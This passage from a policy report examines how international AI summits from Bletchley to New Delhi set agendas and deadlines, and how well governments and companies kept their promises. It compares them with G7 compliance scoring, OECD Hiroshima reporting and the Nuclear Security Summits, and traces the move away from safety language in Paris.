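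Outside groups have mostly tracked companies' promises. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites, scored the 16 original company signatories and no governments. After the New Delhi summit, the nonprofit Partnership on AI promised in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track progress towards "past and future commitments" from the summits. If the nonprofit includes governments' promises about their own conduct, its tracker will probably be the first to do so.

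### How researchers score the G7 and G20

Other summits have had outside scorers for decades. The G7 Research Group, a volunteer network based at the University of Toronto, has published yearly reports since 1996 on whether the G7 countries and the EU keep their summit promises. A sister group covers the G20. Analysts choose some of the promises and search public sources for what each member did after the summit. A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The group averages the scores and converts the average *s* to a percentage:

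compliance = 50 × (*s* + 1)

At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, for example, G7 leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. Six of the eight members received +1, while Japan and the United States received 0. The average of 0.75 converts to 87.5%, which the group rounds to 88%.

*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives G7 members' latest overall compliance score as 80%, based on 20 of the 148 commitments made at Kananaskis. The two previous summits scored 92% and 96%, and *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 summit in Évian, gives a long-run average of 78%. Partial compliance counts as half in these scores, so they can be higher than the share of promises fully kept. The 80% is based on 160 individual scores, of which 106 were for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance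 and nine for none. Members therefore fully complied in about two thirds of cases.

Promises about AI have done well:

| Summit | What leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G7, Biarritz, 2019 | To continue to explore ways to advance their work on AI, share research and bring initiatives together | 100% |
| G20, New Delhi, 2023 | To promote cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI | 100% |
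| G7, Apulia, 2024 | To work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| G7, Kananaskis, 2025 | To sustain investment in AI adoption by smaller firms | 88% |
| G7, Kananaskis, 2025 | To adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% |

The main criticism of such figures is that governments tend to promise what they already intend to do, so a high score may mean that the promise was easy. For example, G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gives full marks to all 20 members, including Russia, China and the United States, for a promise to hold further discussions. It is hard to see how a government could have failed. The Biarritz promise to "continue to explore ways", which scored 100% in G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020), was about as undemanding. Equal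 opportunity at work is a harder aim, but the leaders promised only to work towards it, and every member except France received full marks in G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025).

One of the most specific promises from Kananaskis was to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with criteria for a minimum standard. It received the summit's lowest score, 31%, and no member received +1. Vague wording doesn't guarantee a good result either. A promise to "foster a common understanding" of transnational repression, in which governments threaten or attack their critics abroad, scored only 56%, with France, Germany and Italy all at −1.

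The scores also can't show what a government would have done without the summit. Analysts count only actions taken after the summit, which excludes old achievements, but a programme that was already in the next year's budget still counts. There is little sign that scoring improves conduct. Germany and Italy each gained 13 points between the interim and final reports on Kananaskis, but they had five more months to act.

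### Scoring one promise from Seoul

The Toronto scale can illustrate how easy an AI summit promise is to check. The ministers' plan for risk thresholds, in paragraph W3 of the AI Seoul Summit statement, is the best candidate for this because it has both a product and a deadline.

| Words in W3 | Can an analyst score them? | Public record by the Paris summit |
|---|---|---|
| "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia | Yes, but almost any meeting would count | An OECD consultation, an expert survey and a session near Paris |
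| "identify thresholds" | Yes, since a shared threshold either exists or doesn't | None |
| "severe" risk and "appropriate mitigations" | No, until somebody defines them | No agreed definition |
| define capabilities "that could pose severe risks" | Partly, because the ministers had already named some | Nothing further in the Paris text |
| "with the ambition of developing proposals" | The proposals can be scored, but not the ambition | No proposed threshold for governments to adopt |
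| "in advance of the AI Action Summit in France" | Yes, the deadline was 10 February 2025 | The deadline passed |

Britain would probably score 0. Its AI Safety Institute helped organise the session near Paris, which counts as work in progress, but there was no proposal. A country that joined the statement and then did nothing would score −1. If half of the 28 signatories, counting the EU, took some part in the work and half did not, the average would be −0.5, or 25%.

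An analyst who thought the ministers had promised only to collaborate would give the active half +1, raising the result to 50%, while one who insisted on a threshold would give everybody −1, lowering the result to 0%. All three analysts would be using the same public record but would disagree about whether "plan" and "ambition" are part of the promise or an excuse for missing it, and the ministers' wording doesn't settle that.

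W3 is also hard to score because it calls for joint work. If no proposal appears, it's unclear whether Rwanda has failed as badly as the United States, which had frontier developers to consult and its own testing institute. The Toronto analysts faced a similar problem with the minerals roadmap and gave five members a score of 0 and three a score of −1. Those scores may be fair, but they measure effort, and a government deciding how to regulate a model needs the threshold itself.

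### Reports under the Hiroshima code

The G7's non-binding Hiroshima AI Process, which leaders started in 2023, includes regular reporting by companies and other organisations. It produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on their systems. In March 2024 G7 ministers decided that someone should monitor how organisations applied the code. They turned to the OECD, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot* (2024). Two months later, in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, leaders supported putting the code into operation, which makes the G7 process the nearest thing to a reporting system that an AI summit declaration has endorsed.

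The OECD opened the reporting system in February 2025, with 39 questions in seven sections. They cover topics such as how an organisation identifies and manages risks, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. Anyone can read the answers. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, examined the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan, seven from the United States, and none from Britain, France or China. The organisations that submitted them ranged from developers of large models to telecoms operators and consultancies, and three had fewer than ten employees. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework submitted a report.

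The reports were hard to compare. They ranged from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

Bogen and colleagues also found most answers too general to verify. Many of the questions had the form "Does your organization do X?", which companies could answer by saying yes and describing their policies. Companies described their red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or other results. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some companies under the heaviest public scrutiny gave less detail, though they could have written the most, and pointed readers to documents on their own websites.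 They can edit those pages at any time, so readers may not be able to tell later what has changed.

It is uncertain whether reporting made anyone more careful. In *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and in other research, organisations said that reporting had internal benefits. Bogen and colleagues mention clearer responsibilities and the discovery of gaps. This is plausible, since writing down who can stop a release may reveal that nobody has that authority. But the evidence is self-reported by organisations that volunteered, and there is no comparison with similar companies that did not report. Participants also objected when University of Tokyo researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports, which would have made weak practices easier to see.

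The OECD has since revised the questions, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now follows the code's 11 actions. Reports received by 1 September 2026 will go into its next analysis. If companies answer the same questions repeatedly, readers could at least see whether a company's account of itself changes. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies also disclose whether anyone has independently audited their answers and, if so, who. They also suggest that governments consider the reports when buying AI systems, which would give companies a commercial reason to submit good ones.

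Governments do not report on themselves. By early 2026, 57 countries had joined the Hiroshima process's "friends" group, but the 39 questions are about organisations that develop or deploy AI. A country can therefore endorse the code without having to show that it persuaded any developer to follow it.

### What the nuclear summits did differently

The Nuclear Security Summits are a closer parallel because governments reported on themselves. President Obama started them to keep highly enriched uranium and plutonium away from terrorists. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016, and 53 countries took part. There were no binding international inspections of nuclear security, which governments had long treated as a purely national matter.

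The leaders' joint communiqués at the nuclear security summits were consensus texts with many caveats. Most of the checkable promises were in "house gifts", which were pledges by one country about its own conduct. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counts more than 935 of them, or about 18 per country. A government might promise to get rid of its highly enriched uranium, ratify a treaty or invite foreign experts to review its security. No other country had to agree to the wording, so none could weaken it, and only one government was responsible if the pledge was broken.

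All 53 countries then published at least one national progress report, and nearly all published one for every summit they attended from 2012. They had rejected a common form before the Seoul summit, so the reports varied greatly in content, but by 2014 and 2016 many had become longer and more precise. The hosts publicised the results. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016* (2016), for example, summarises the final round. Outsiders could also check the claims. Arms Control Association (2012) used public sources to track more than 60 national pledges from the first summit and judged about 80% of them complete within two years. This figure counts only finished pledges, so it is a stricter measure than Toronto's 80%.

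Some pledges were joint "gift baskets", which let a smaller group of countries go further than the communiqué. In the best known, from 2014, governments promised to follow the security guidance of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), assess themselves, seek outside reviews and make sure their security staff were competent (NTI, *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report*). They then lodged the pledge with the IAEA, which circulated it to all its members as INFCIRC/869. Governments did the same with several other gift baskets (NTI 2019).

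Lodging a pledge in this way did not make it binding, but it let countries join after the summits ended. Jordan joined in November 2015, the first country to do so outside a summit (Nuclear Security Summit's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*). India and China joined in 2016, and the IAEA page for the circular records a communication from Switzerland in 2020. Checking was weaker for joint statements than for house gifts. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list which countries joined each joint statement, but not how far each country carried it out.

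### Whether the checking changed anything

The strongest evidence concerns highly enriched uranium. Fourteen countries removed all of theirs between December 2010 and August 2017, and nine of them had taken part in the nuclear security summits. Mexico and Ukraine finished in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit, and Argentina in April 2016, when the last summit ended. A treaty amendment on protecting nuclear material, agreed in 2005, got the ratifications it needed on the eve of that last summit. The timing suggests that leaders wanted something to announce and that officials hurried to meet the summit dates.

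The material might have been removed without the summits. The United States had been helping countries to remove it since well before 2010, and five of the fourteen countries it was removed from never took part in a summit. The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from more than 50 to 22, a figure that supporters of the summits often cite, but that decline began before the first summit. Kutchesfahani and colleagues say the summits "accelerated" removal, which seems about right.

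The treaty on protecting nuclear material required its parties to inform the IAEA of the laws they had passed to carry it out. Kees Nederlof, a Dutch ambassador who worked on the summits, writes in the same volume that only a small portion complied. Countries were far more likely to report to the summits, where presidents and prime ministers met, even though those reports were voluntary. The comparison is imperfect because the treaty had many more members, some with few officials to spare, and the summit countries were a selected and fairly keen group. Even so, it seems that a leader's reluctance to arrive with nothing to show can matter more than a legal duty to report.

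This motive disappeared with the summits. In 2016 governments set up a contact group of senior officials to meet every year, and its tasks included "promoting and assessing implementation" of the summit commitments, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office. The United States also tried, mostly without success, to get countries to bring pledges to the IAEA's ministerial meetings as they had to the summits. Laura Holgate, formerly the chief American negotiator, wrote in 2018 that momentum had slowed and that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges". Governments had also complained, in the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Consolidated Reporting*, that overlapping reporting requests took up a great deal of staff time.

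AI summits bring leaders together repeatedly, but they lack the "house gifts" of the Nuclear Security Summits, which were pledges that individual countries made on their own. The nearest equivalents are the practical results that DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) describes as typical of the series, such as Britain's AI Safety Institute. Anyone could see that the institute had opened. Safety promises are harder to check than uranium shipments because a country can't weigh or ship a dangerous capability, but some could still be checked. For example, Britain could promise to publish, before each summit, how many frontier models its institute had tested before release and how many developers had refused testing. It could make that promise in Geneva without asking ninety other governments to agree on the wording.

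## How the summits shape agendas and deadlines

If Britain did publish such figures before Geneva, it would have done so because of the meeting's approaching date and subject, not because another government ordered it to. This is agenda-setting, one of the "other inputs" in a control structure. Suppose an airport's managers call a meeting for March about near-collisions on the taxiways. The notice doesn't direct any aircraft or measure anything, but by March the tower staff will probably have reviewed their records and may have changed a procedure.

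A summit's subject affects which hazards officials work on. Its date gives governments and companies a deadline for having something to announce. Shared terms such as "frontier AI" affect which models officials have in mind when they write a rule or a test. A summit can have one of these effects without the others. France moved the subject of the Paris summit away from the plans made in Seoul, but the date still mattered. France announced more than €109 billion in investment pledges for its AI sector, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank.

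### How a summit text is made

The host starts by choosing the themes. The UK government published five objectives for Bletchley on 4 September 2023, eight weeks before the summit, and the first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. France chose five themes for Paris: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The Council of the EU's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a note from France to other EU governments, says that President Macron appointed a special envoy, Anne Bouverot, to run the preparations with five thematic envoys. An international steering committee received regular updates, and one member wrote in Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* that the organisers had sought a broad range of advice, though they sought it on the themes France had chosen.

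In a note dated 26 November 2024, France suggested three main deliverables: a global platform for open and inclusive AI, information and investment for sustainable AI, and clearer global governance. All three subjects appear in the Paris statement, which EU governments first discussed in draft seven weeks after the note. In the note, France didn't mention risk thresholds or the companies' safety frameworks, both of which were due by the summit.

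Working groups then develop the themes. The Paris group on governance brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations over seven months. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who co-chaired the group, describes the result. The group compiled a review of existing governance initiatives from what the organisations running them had declared. The rapporteurs felt they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify this information, so they did not publish the review but shared it with the group and with officials working on the UN's digital compact. In the summit statement, governments reported only that they had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance.

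India organised its preparations around seven themes, which it called chakras. It chaired all seven working groups, with co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. More than 100 countries took part, according to India's Press Information Bureau. The group on economic growth and social good met in Lucknow and online on 12 January 2026, five weeks before the summit, according to Elets eGov's *IndiaAI convenes hybrid working group meeting on AI for economic growth* (2026). The copy of the declaration from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, has seven sections between the preamble and the conclusion, one for each theme. These headings came from India's plan, though other countries could influence the text under them.

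The next stage is drafting, and the Council of the EU's papers describe the European side of it. The European Commission takes part on behalf of the EU, but it must show the drafts to the member governments and get their approval.

| Summit | EU governments see drafts | Text goes for approval | Summit opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 8 May 2024 | 13 May | 21 May |
| Paris | 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 | 4 February | 10 February |
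| New Delhi | 10 February 2026 (a revised draft) | 13 February | 18 February |

For the Seoul summit, the Commission had to combine two steps of the approval procedure because the organisers told it "only at a late stage" which documents they wanted signed, according to the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024). National delegations discussed three texts at a single meeting and could send written comments. The final versions came five days later.

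EU governments had more time before Paris, and the Council of the EU records that the final version reflected the delegations' feedback. It doesn't identify what changed, so the papers show that governments had a chance to influence the text but not how far they succeeded. By February, the Council's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked each government simply to answer "YES or NO". At 19:09 on 6 February, the Council recorded that all of them had voted yes. A version circulated the next day made a "minor update" to the title.

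The wording of the New Delhi declaration was even more clearly settled before anyone arrived. Between the Council of the EU's revised draft of 10 February and the final declaration, the drafters corrected spelling, grammar and punctuation, removed a placeholder for the number of countries, and filled in the list of endorsers, but they changed no commitments. The text that EU governments received for approval, the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), matches the draft from three days earlier. EU ambassadors had it on their agenda for 18 February, the summit's first official day, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

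Any bargaining over substance had therefore finished at least eight days before the summit. India still published the declaration a day late, but only to collect more signatures. According to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026), India's IT minister told reporters that the declaration had more than 70 signatories and that he hoped to pass 80. A government that wants a particular promise in the text needs to secure it before the summit begins.

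### Why the host has so much control

Hosts can do this because the series has no permanent secretariat to keep a list of unfinished work and present it to the next host. It also has no fixed membership. The host decides whom to invite, so a country that cared about an earlier plan is not guaranteed an invitation. Finally, the series has no standing mandate, since no founding treaty or resolution lists subjects that every summit must cover.

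Velasco and colleagues point out that governments usually create an organisation by agreement, and its secretariat then convenes the meetings, as with the UN climate conferences. The AI summits instead came first, and any organisation would have to grow out of them. The next host is also chosen informally. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* criticises the lack of a transparent selection process, which makes it hard for civil society groups to plan ahead. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, discusses the series under the heading "Formalizing Global AI Summit Series", but little beyond the meeting itself has become regular.

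The effect was easiest to see in Paris, where the French programme left out any follow-up with companies on their safety frameworks, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence and security think tank. Nobody had the authority to put the item back. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported that Switzerland's president likewise announced international law as a theme for the next summit when announcing that Geneva would host it.

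Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that host control has advantages. A president or prime minister who can shape a summit has a reason to work for its success, and the attention of heads of government helps negotiators get promises from others. A standard agenda might make leaders less willing to host. Henry de Zoete, who co-wrote the memo, led Britain's preparations for Bletchley, so he and his colleagues know this first-hand but are not neutral judges of how well the first summits went.

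Velasco and colleagues propose keeping the host's role but adding more structure. A small core team would stay on from summit to summit, alongside staff whom each host appoints. Three successive hosts would plan together, as three successive presidencies of the Council of the EU do through a shared 18-month programme. One track would deal only with advanced AI. They suggest 16 possible members for it, including China, the United States and the EU, with leading companies perhaps as observers. The host would set the agenda of a second, broader track on AI in the public interest.

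If Britain, South Korea and France had agreed a joint programme in 2024, it could have listed the threshold proposals due before the Paris summit. France would then have had to ask the others to remove them. Because there was no such programme, France was able to leave them out without asking.

| Proposal from January 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A core team that continues between summits | Not adopted |
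| Three successive hosts planning together | Partly: two successive hosts are cooperating |
| Hosts chosen two years ahead | Partly: the 2028 host came forward two years ahead, but Switzerland had about 16 months |
| A separate track for advanced AI | Not adopted |
| Technical meetings between annual summits | Not adopted as part of the series |

In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues found that the series still relied on informal governance, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat, and they repeated the main proposals. The closest thing to joint planning is the United Arab Emirates' plan, announced in New Delhi, to co-chair the Geneva summit and host the one after it, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*. The memo may have had little to do with this, since Britain had already co-chaired Seoul after hosting Bletchley, and India co-chaired Paris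 before hosting New Delhi. India's summit also suggests that pairing two hosts does little to keep a subject on the agenda, since the thresholds did not return there either.

### Testing the deadline effect

Velasco and colleagues call the summits a "forcing function", meaning that they make people act by a certain time. If that is right, announcements should cluster around the summits. The national institutes that test AI are a good case for checking this, because each was founded on a definite date.

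| Country | Institute announced or launched | Position relative to the nearest summit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 November 2023 | During Bletchley |
| United Kingdom | 2 November 2023 | During Bletchley |
| Japan | 14 February 2024 | 97 days before Seoul |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | During Seoul |
| Canada | 12 November 2024 | 90 days before Paris |
| South Korea | 27 November 2024 | 75 days before Paris |
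| India | 30 January 2025 | 11 days before Paris |
| France | 31 January 2025 | 10 days before Paris |
| Australia | 25 November 2025 | 85 days before New Delhi |

Five of the nine dates fall during a summit or in the two weeks before one. Those periods make up about 6% of the days between October 2023 and November 2025, so random dates would place fewer than one institute in them on average. The two-week limit is arbitrary and governments copy each other, but coincidence is a poor explanation. Canada and South Korea also launched their institutes within about a week of the institutes' first network meeting, in San Francisco, which the summits had helped bring about.

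Governments timed these announcements for the summits, but they might have set up institutes anyway. Britain announced a taskforce on foundation models in April 2023, before it announced the summit that June, and the taskforce became the institute. Without Bletchley, Britain would probably still have had a government team testing models, perhaps under another name. In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that gave the standards agency NIST new work on AI testing, so the government needed somebody to do that work with or without a summit. The order's date, two days before Bletchley, may have been chosen with the summit in mind. A summit date can bring an announcement forward by more than it speeds up the hiring and testing that follow. The Commerce Department, for example, did not name a director for the American institute until February 2024.

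The case for a larger effect is stronger in the countries that followed. Within about two years, several governments with few or no frontier developers set up bodies with similar names and tasks. They could have given the work to existing regulators or universities, and some did build on such organisations. Bletchley gave them a model to copy and later a network to join, but it was not the only influence. Japan might well have created an institute without Britain's example, since it chaired the G7 when the Hiroshima process began.

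Other work also followed the summit calendar. At Bletchley, Britain and its partners announced £80 million for responsible AI in Africa. Before the San Francisco meeting, the European Commission described plans for the institutes to present a prototype joint test and discuss how to expand it in preparation for the Paris summit. Few other occasions would have given so many governments the same deadline, though a bilateral visit or a budget speech could have served as one for some of this work.

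The deadlines worked best where one government or company could finish the work alone, or where a few technical teams could do it together. An institute needs only a decision and some money from one government, while the shared thresholds needed agreement among many governments as well as better science. A deadline can end a delay caused by low priority, but it does much less to resolve disagreement or supply missing knowledge.

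### The spread of "frontier AI"

The Bletchley Declaration gave "frontier AI" a definition that 28 countries, including China, and the EU accepted. The term was already in use. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the industry group Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and the British government used the word "frontier" in its preparations for the summit. A shared definition is useful for control because governments that mean different models by the same word can't compare their rules or test results.

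The definition was relative to the best models of the day. This keeps a declaration from going out of date, but a company needs to know whether a law applies to it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, therefore sets a fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute. The EU uses a different term, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and a lower threshold. So the term "frontier" entered some laws but did not lead to a common threshold, and the California legislators could have taken it from the companies as easily as from Bletchley.

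Officials at Bletchley had used "frontier" to single out dangerous capabilities, but governments soon used the word less. It does not appear in the Council of the EU's version of the Paris statement or in the New Delhi declaration. It now mostly identifies the companies, as in the title of their pledges from India, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes.

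### Achievement or distraction

Supporters can argue that setting the agenda is the most useful thing the summits do, and worthwhile even without binding rules. According to Velasco and colleagues, no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems, and the summits led some countries to give AI governance a higher priority. Leaders have little time, and a subject they must discuss in public gets staff, briefings and money it would otherwise lack. This form of influence may also be the only one available. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reads the American endorsement in New Delhi as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures.

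By the same argument, a host can also draw attention away from a topic. Brookings also found that New Delhi signalled a shift from safety as the organising idea towards the spread and use of AI. If the summits deserve credit for making ministers think about loss of control in 2023, they are also partly responsible when ministers spend the next summit on other things. Many countries would call this shift a correction, since they worry more about being left without AI than about frontier models.

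Critics go further and argue that summits displace binding work by giving governments a place to defer difficult proposals. Participants at Bletchley put off several ideas to later summits, including government testing early in a model's training, limits on how often a model may fail, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. None became a rule in the later declarations. A signed text can also satisfy public demand for action. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the New Delhi declaration was too generic to protect the public.

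The record only partly supports this argument. During the years of the summits, the EU, South Korea, California and New York all adopted binding rules. Governments also completed a binding Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed it in September 2024, less than four months after the Seoul summit. Some of the same countries could evidently attend summits and negotiate law at the same time. But the treaty does not set limits for dangerous capabilities. The critics have a stronger case on that subject, because governments left it to the summits and then stopped pursuing it.

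Evidence of displacement would be a government that was ready to negotiate binding limits but held back because a summit was coming. The public record of the four summits contains no clear example. American opposition to formal structures would have blocked most global agreements anyway, so the more realistic loss is a smaller agreement among willing countries. The ministers in Seoul could have asked a few governments to draft thresholds and report on a fixed date, regardless of who chaired the next summit. Instead, they tied the work to that summit, whose host had other priorities.

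## What changed in Paris in 2025

In their Paris statement, governments used "safe" or "safety" six times and praised the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, so CSIS slightly overstates the change when it says the concept "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents. But the governments no longer mentioned frontier AI or catastrophic harm, and they had no plan for acting on either.

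### Word counts for the four summits

The counts cover the body of each text, excluding titles, headings and lists of signatories. They include plurals, compounds such as "risk-based" and names such as "AI Safety Summit", but not "safeguard", "inclusivity", "sustainability" or "social safety nets". The Paris figures are based on the final text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website (2025), and the New Delhi figures are based on the copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade. Lengths are approximate.

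| Text | Length in words | Safe, safety | Risk | Frontier | Catastrophic, severe | Inclusive | Sustainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1,135 | 15 | 18 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Seoul, leaders | 680 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Seoul, annex | 430 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul, ministers | 1,750 | 24 | 22 | 13 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Paris | 795 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| New Delhi | 890 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

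The Paris statement is shorter than the Bletchley Declaration, so word rates are a fairer comparison than counts. "Safe" and "safety" fell from about 13 to 8 per thousand words, while "risk" fell from 16 to about one. "Sustainable" became nearly three times as common. "Inclusive" stayed at about five per thousand words, although France considered wider inclusion one of its main departures from the earlier summits.

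The six uses of "safe" and "safety" in the Paris statement commit governments to very little. Two are in lists of adjectives describing the AI that governments want, such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Another is in a list of questions for a "global reflection", together with gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property. The other three are in paragraph 5, where governments wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments made there.

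The only risk the Paris signatories promised to keep working on was a risk to "information integrity", which roughly means disinformation. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments had also mentioned disinformation, but their main fears were misuse and loss of control. They had also set out an "agenda for addressing frontier AI risk", under which they would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and each country would develop policies to ensure safety in light of them. The Paris text contains neither a similar agenda nor the thresholds planned in Seoul.

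In New Delhi, governments used none of the words in the table. They left out both "safety" and "risk", which were already missing from the draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February 2026, but they did note that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained important. At Bletchley, governments had affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". The drafters may well have adapted the Bletchley sentence, removing both the risks and the urgency. But they also dropped "inclusive" and "sustainable", the two words in the title of the Paris statement, so the Indian text does not simply continue the French one.

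### How France chose the name and the subject

The summits' subject began to change before Paris. At Bletchley, governments expected to hold "future international AI Safety Summits", but South Korea called its meeting the AI Seoul Summit and added innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* refers to the upcoming "AI Action Summit" in France, so France had settled on the name by 21 May 2024, more than five months before the American presidential election.

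Anne Bouverot, the French envoy, explained the change from "safety" to "action" in the summit's name on 19 July 2024 in a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024). She thought the word "safety" tended to focus attention on the risks and so "prevent people from being on the front foot". "Action" would show people that governments were "not just meeting to meet". France did not want further voluntary commitments, although it would take stock of the existing ones and follow the safety institutes' work. When the host objected that nobody checks such commitments, Bouverot agreed and said France wanted to move towards technical standards, with companies publishing how they measured up.

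Her priority was AI in the public interest. She wanted to help countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia get computing power, data and practical training. She described this as a "very loud and clear message" from people she met. She asked what a summit about red teaming or frontier models would mean to citizens around the world, and preferred to discuss how AI could help detect cancer or improve education.

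France later placed safety under "trust", one of its five themes for the summit. The French foreign ministry set three objectives: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI; AI that does less damage to the environment; and effective and inclusive global governance. It also said the summit built on those at Bletchley and Seoul.

Some participants saw little sign of that. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers relegated discussion of the new International AI Safety Report to a back room. Groups that wanted to present companies' safety frameworks or emerging security threats had to arrange their own sessions in hotels around Paris.

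### Why the United States and Britain refused

Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 signed the Paris statement, including China. The six that did not sign were the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that several Bletchley participants besides the United States and Britain refused, but it is unclear from the list of signatories alone whether the last four refused or were never asked.

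The US government gave no immediate reason, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that day. Three days later, Davies (2025) wrote in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that it still had not said exactly why. Most explanations therefore rely on Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February, or on reports of what American negotiators had wanted.

"I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," Vance said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He had come to talk about opportunity, and he made four points:

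- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard".
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship.
- AI should create jobs for American workers.

Vance criticised the EU's rules on online content and privacy, and said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes him as adding that this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window".

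The speech explains American policy better than it explains the refusal, since a non-binding statement would not have regulated any company. Reports about the negotiations give more specific reasons. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a story in *The Times* that the United States had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* lists the same three objections, and CSIS adds a fourth, to the language on inclusivity and diversity. These reports are plausible but unofficial. If they are right, France met only one of the first three demands. The final text omits existential risk but mentions UN resolutions, a planned UN scientific panel and an international discussion on AI and the environment.

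On the day Britain refused to sign, the prime minister's office said the declaration did not reflect Britain's "policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). The office wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more about "harder questions around national security". A spokesman denied any link with the American decision, saying "This isn't about the US." In the letter of July 2025, Twycross gave the same two reasons. She pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so the subject of sustainability, at least, was not why Britain refused to sign the declaration.

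Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Jeni Tennison, who runs the nonprofit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that Britain might simply be trying to stay on good terms with President Trump and American investors. A year later, Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, with no mention of global governance or national security in it, so it evidently did not apply its Paris objections as a fixed test.

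Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Davies that the statement was weak and did not address security threats, and that "this weakness led countries not to sign". This common interpretation partly fits Britain, which wanted more on security but also complained about governance. It doesn't fit the United States, because Vance dismissed safety as the subject of the meeting and the reported American demands would have kept extreme risks out of the text. If France had restored the Bletchley language, Britain might have signed, but the United States would probably have been even less likely to.

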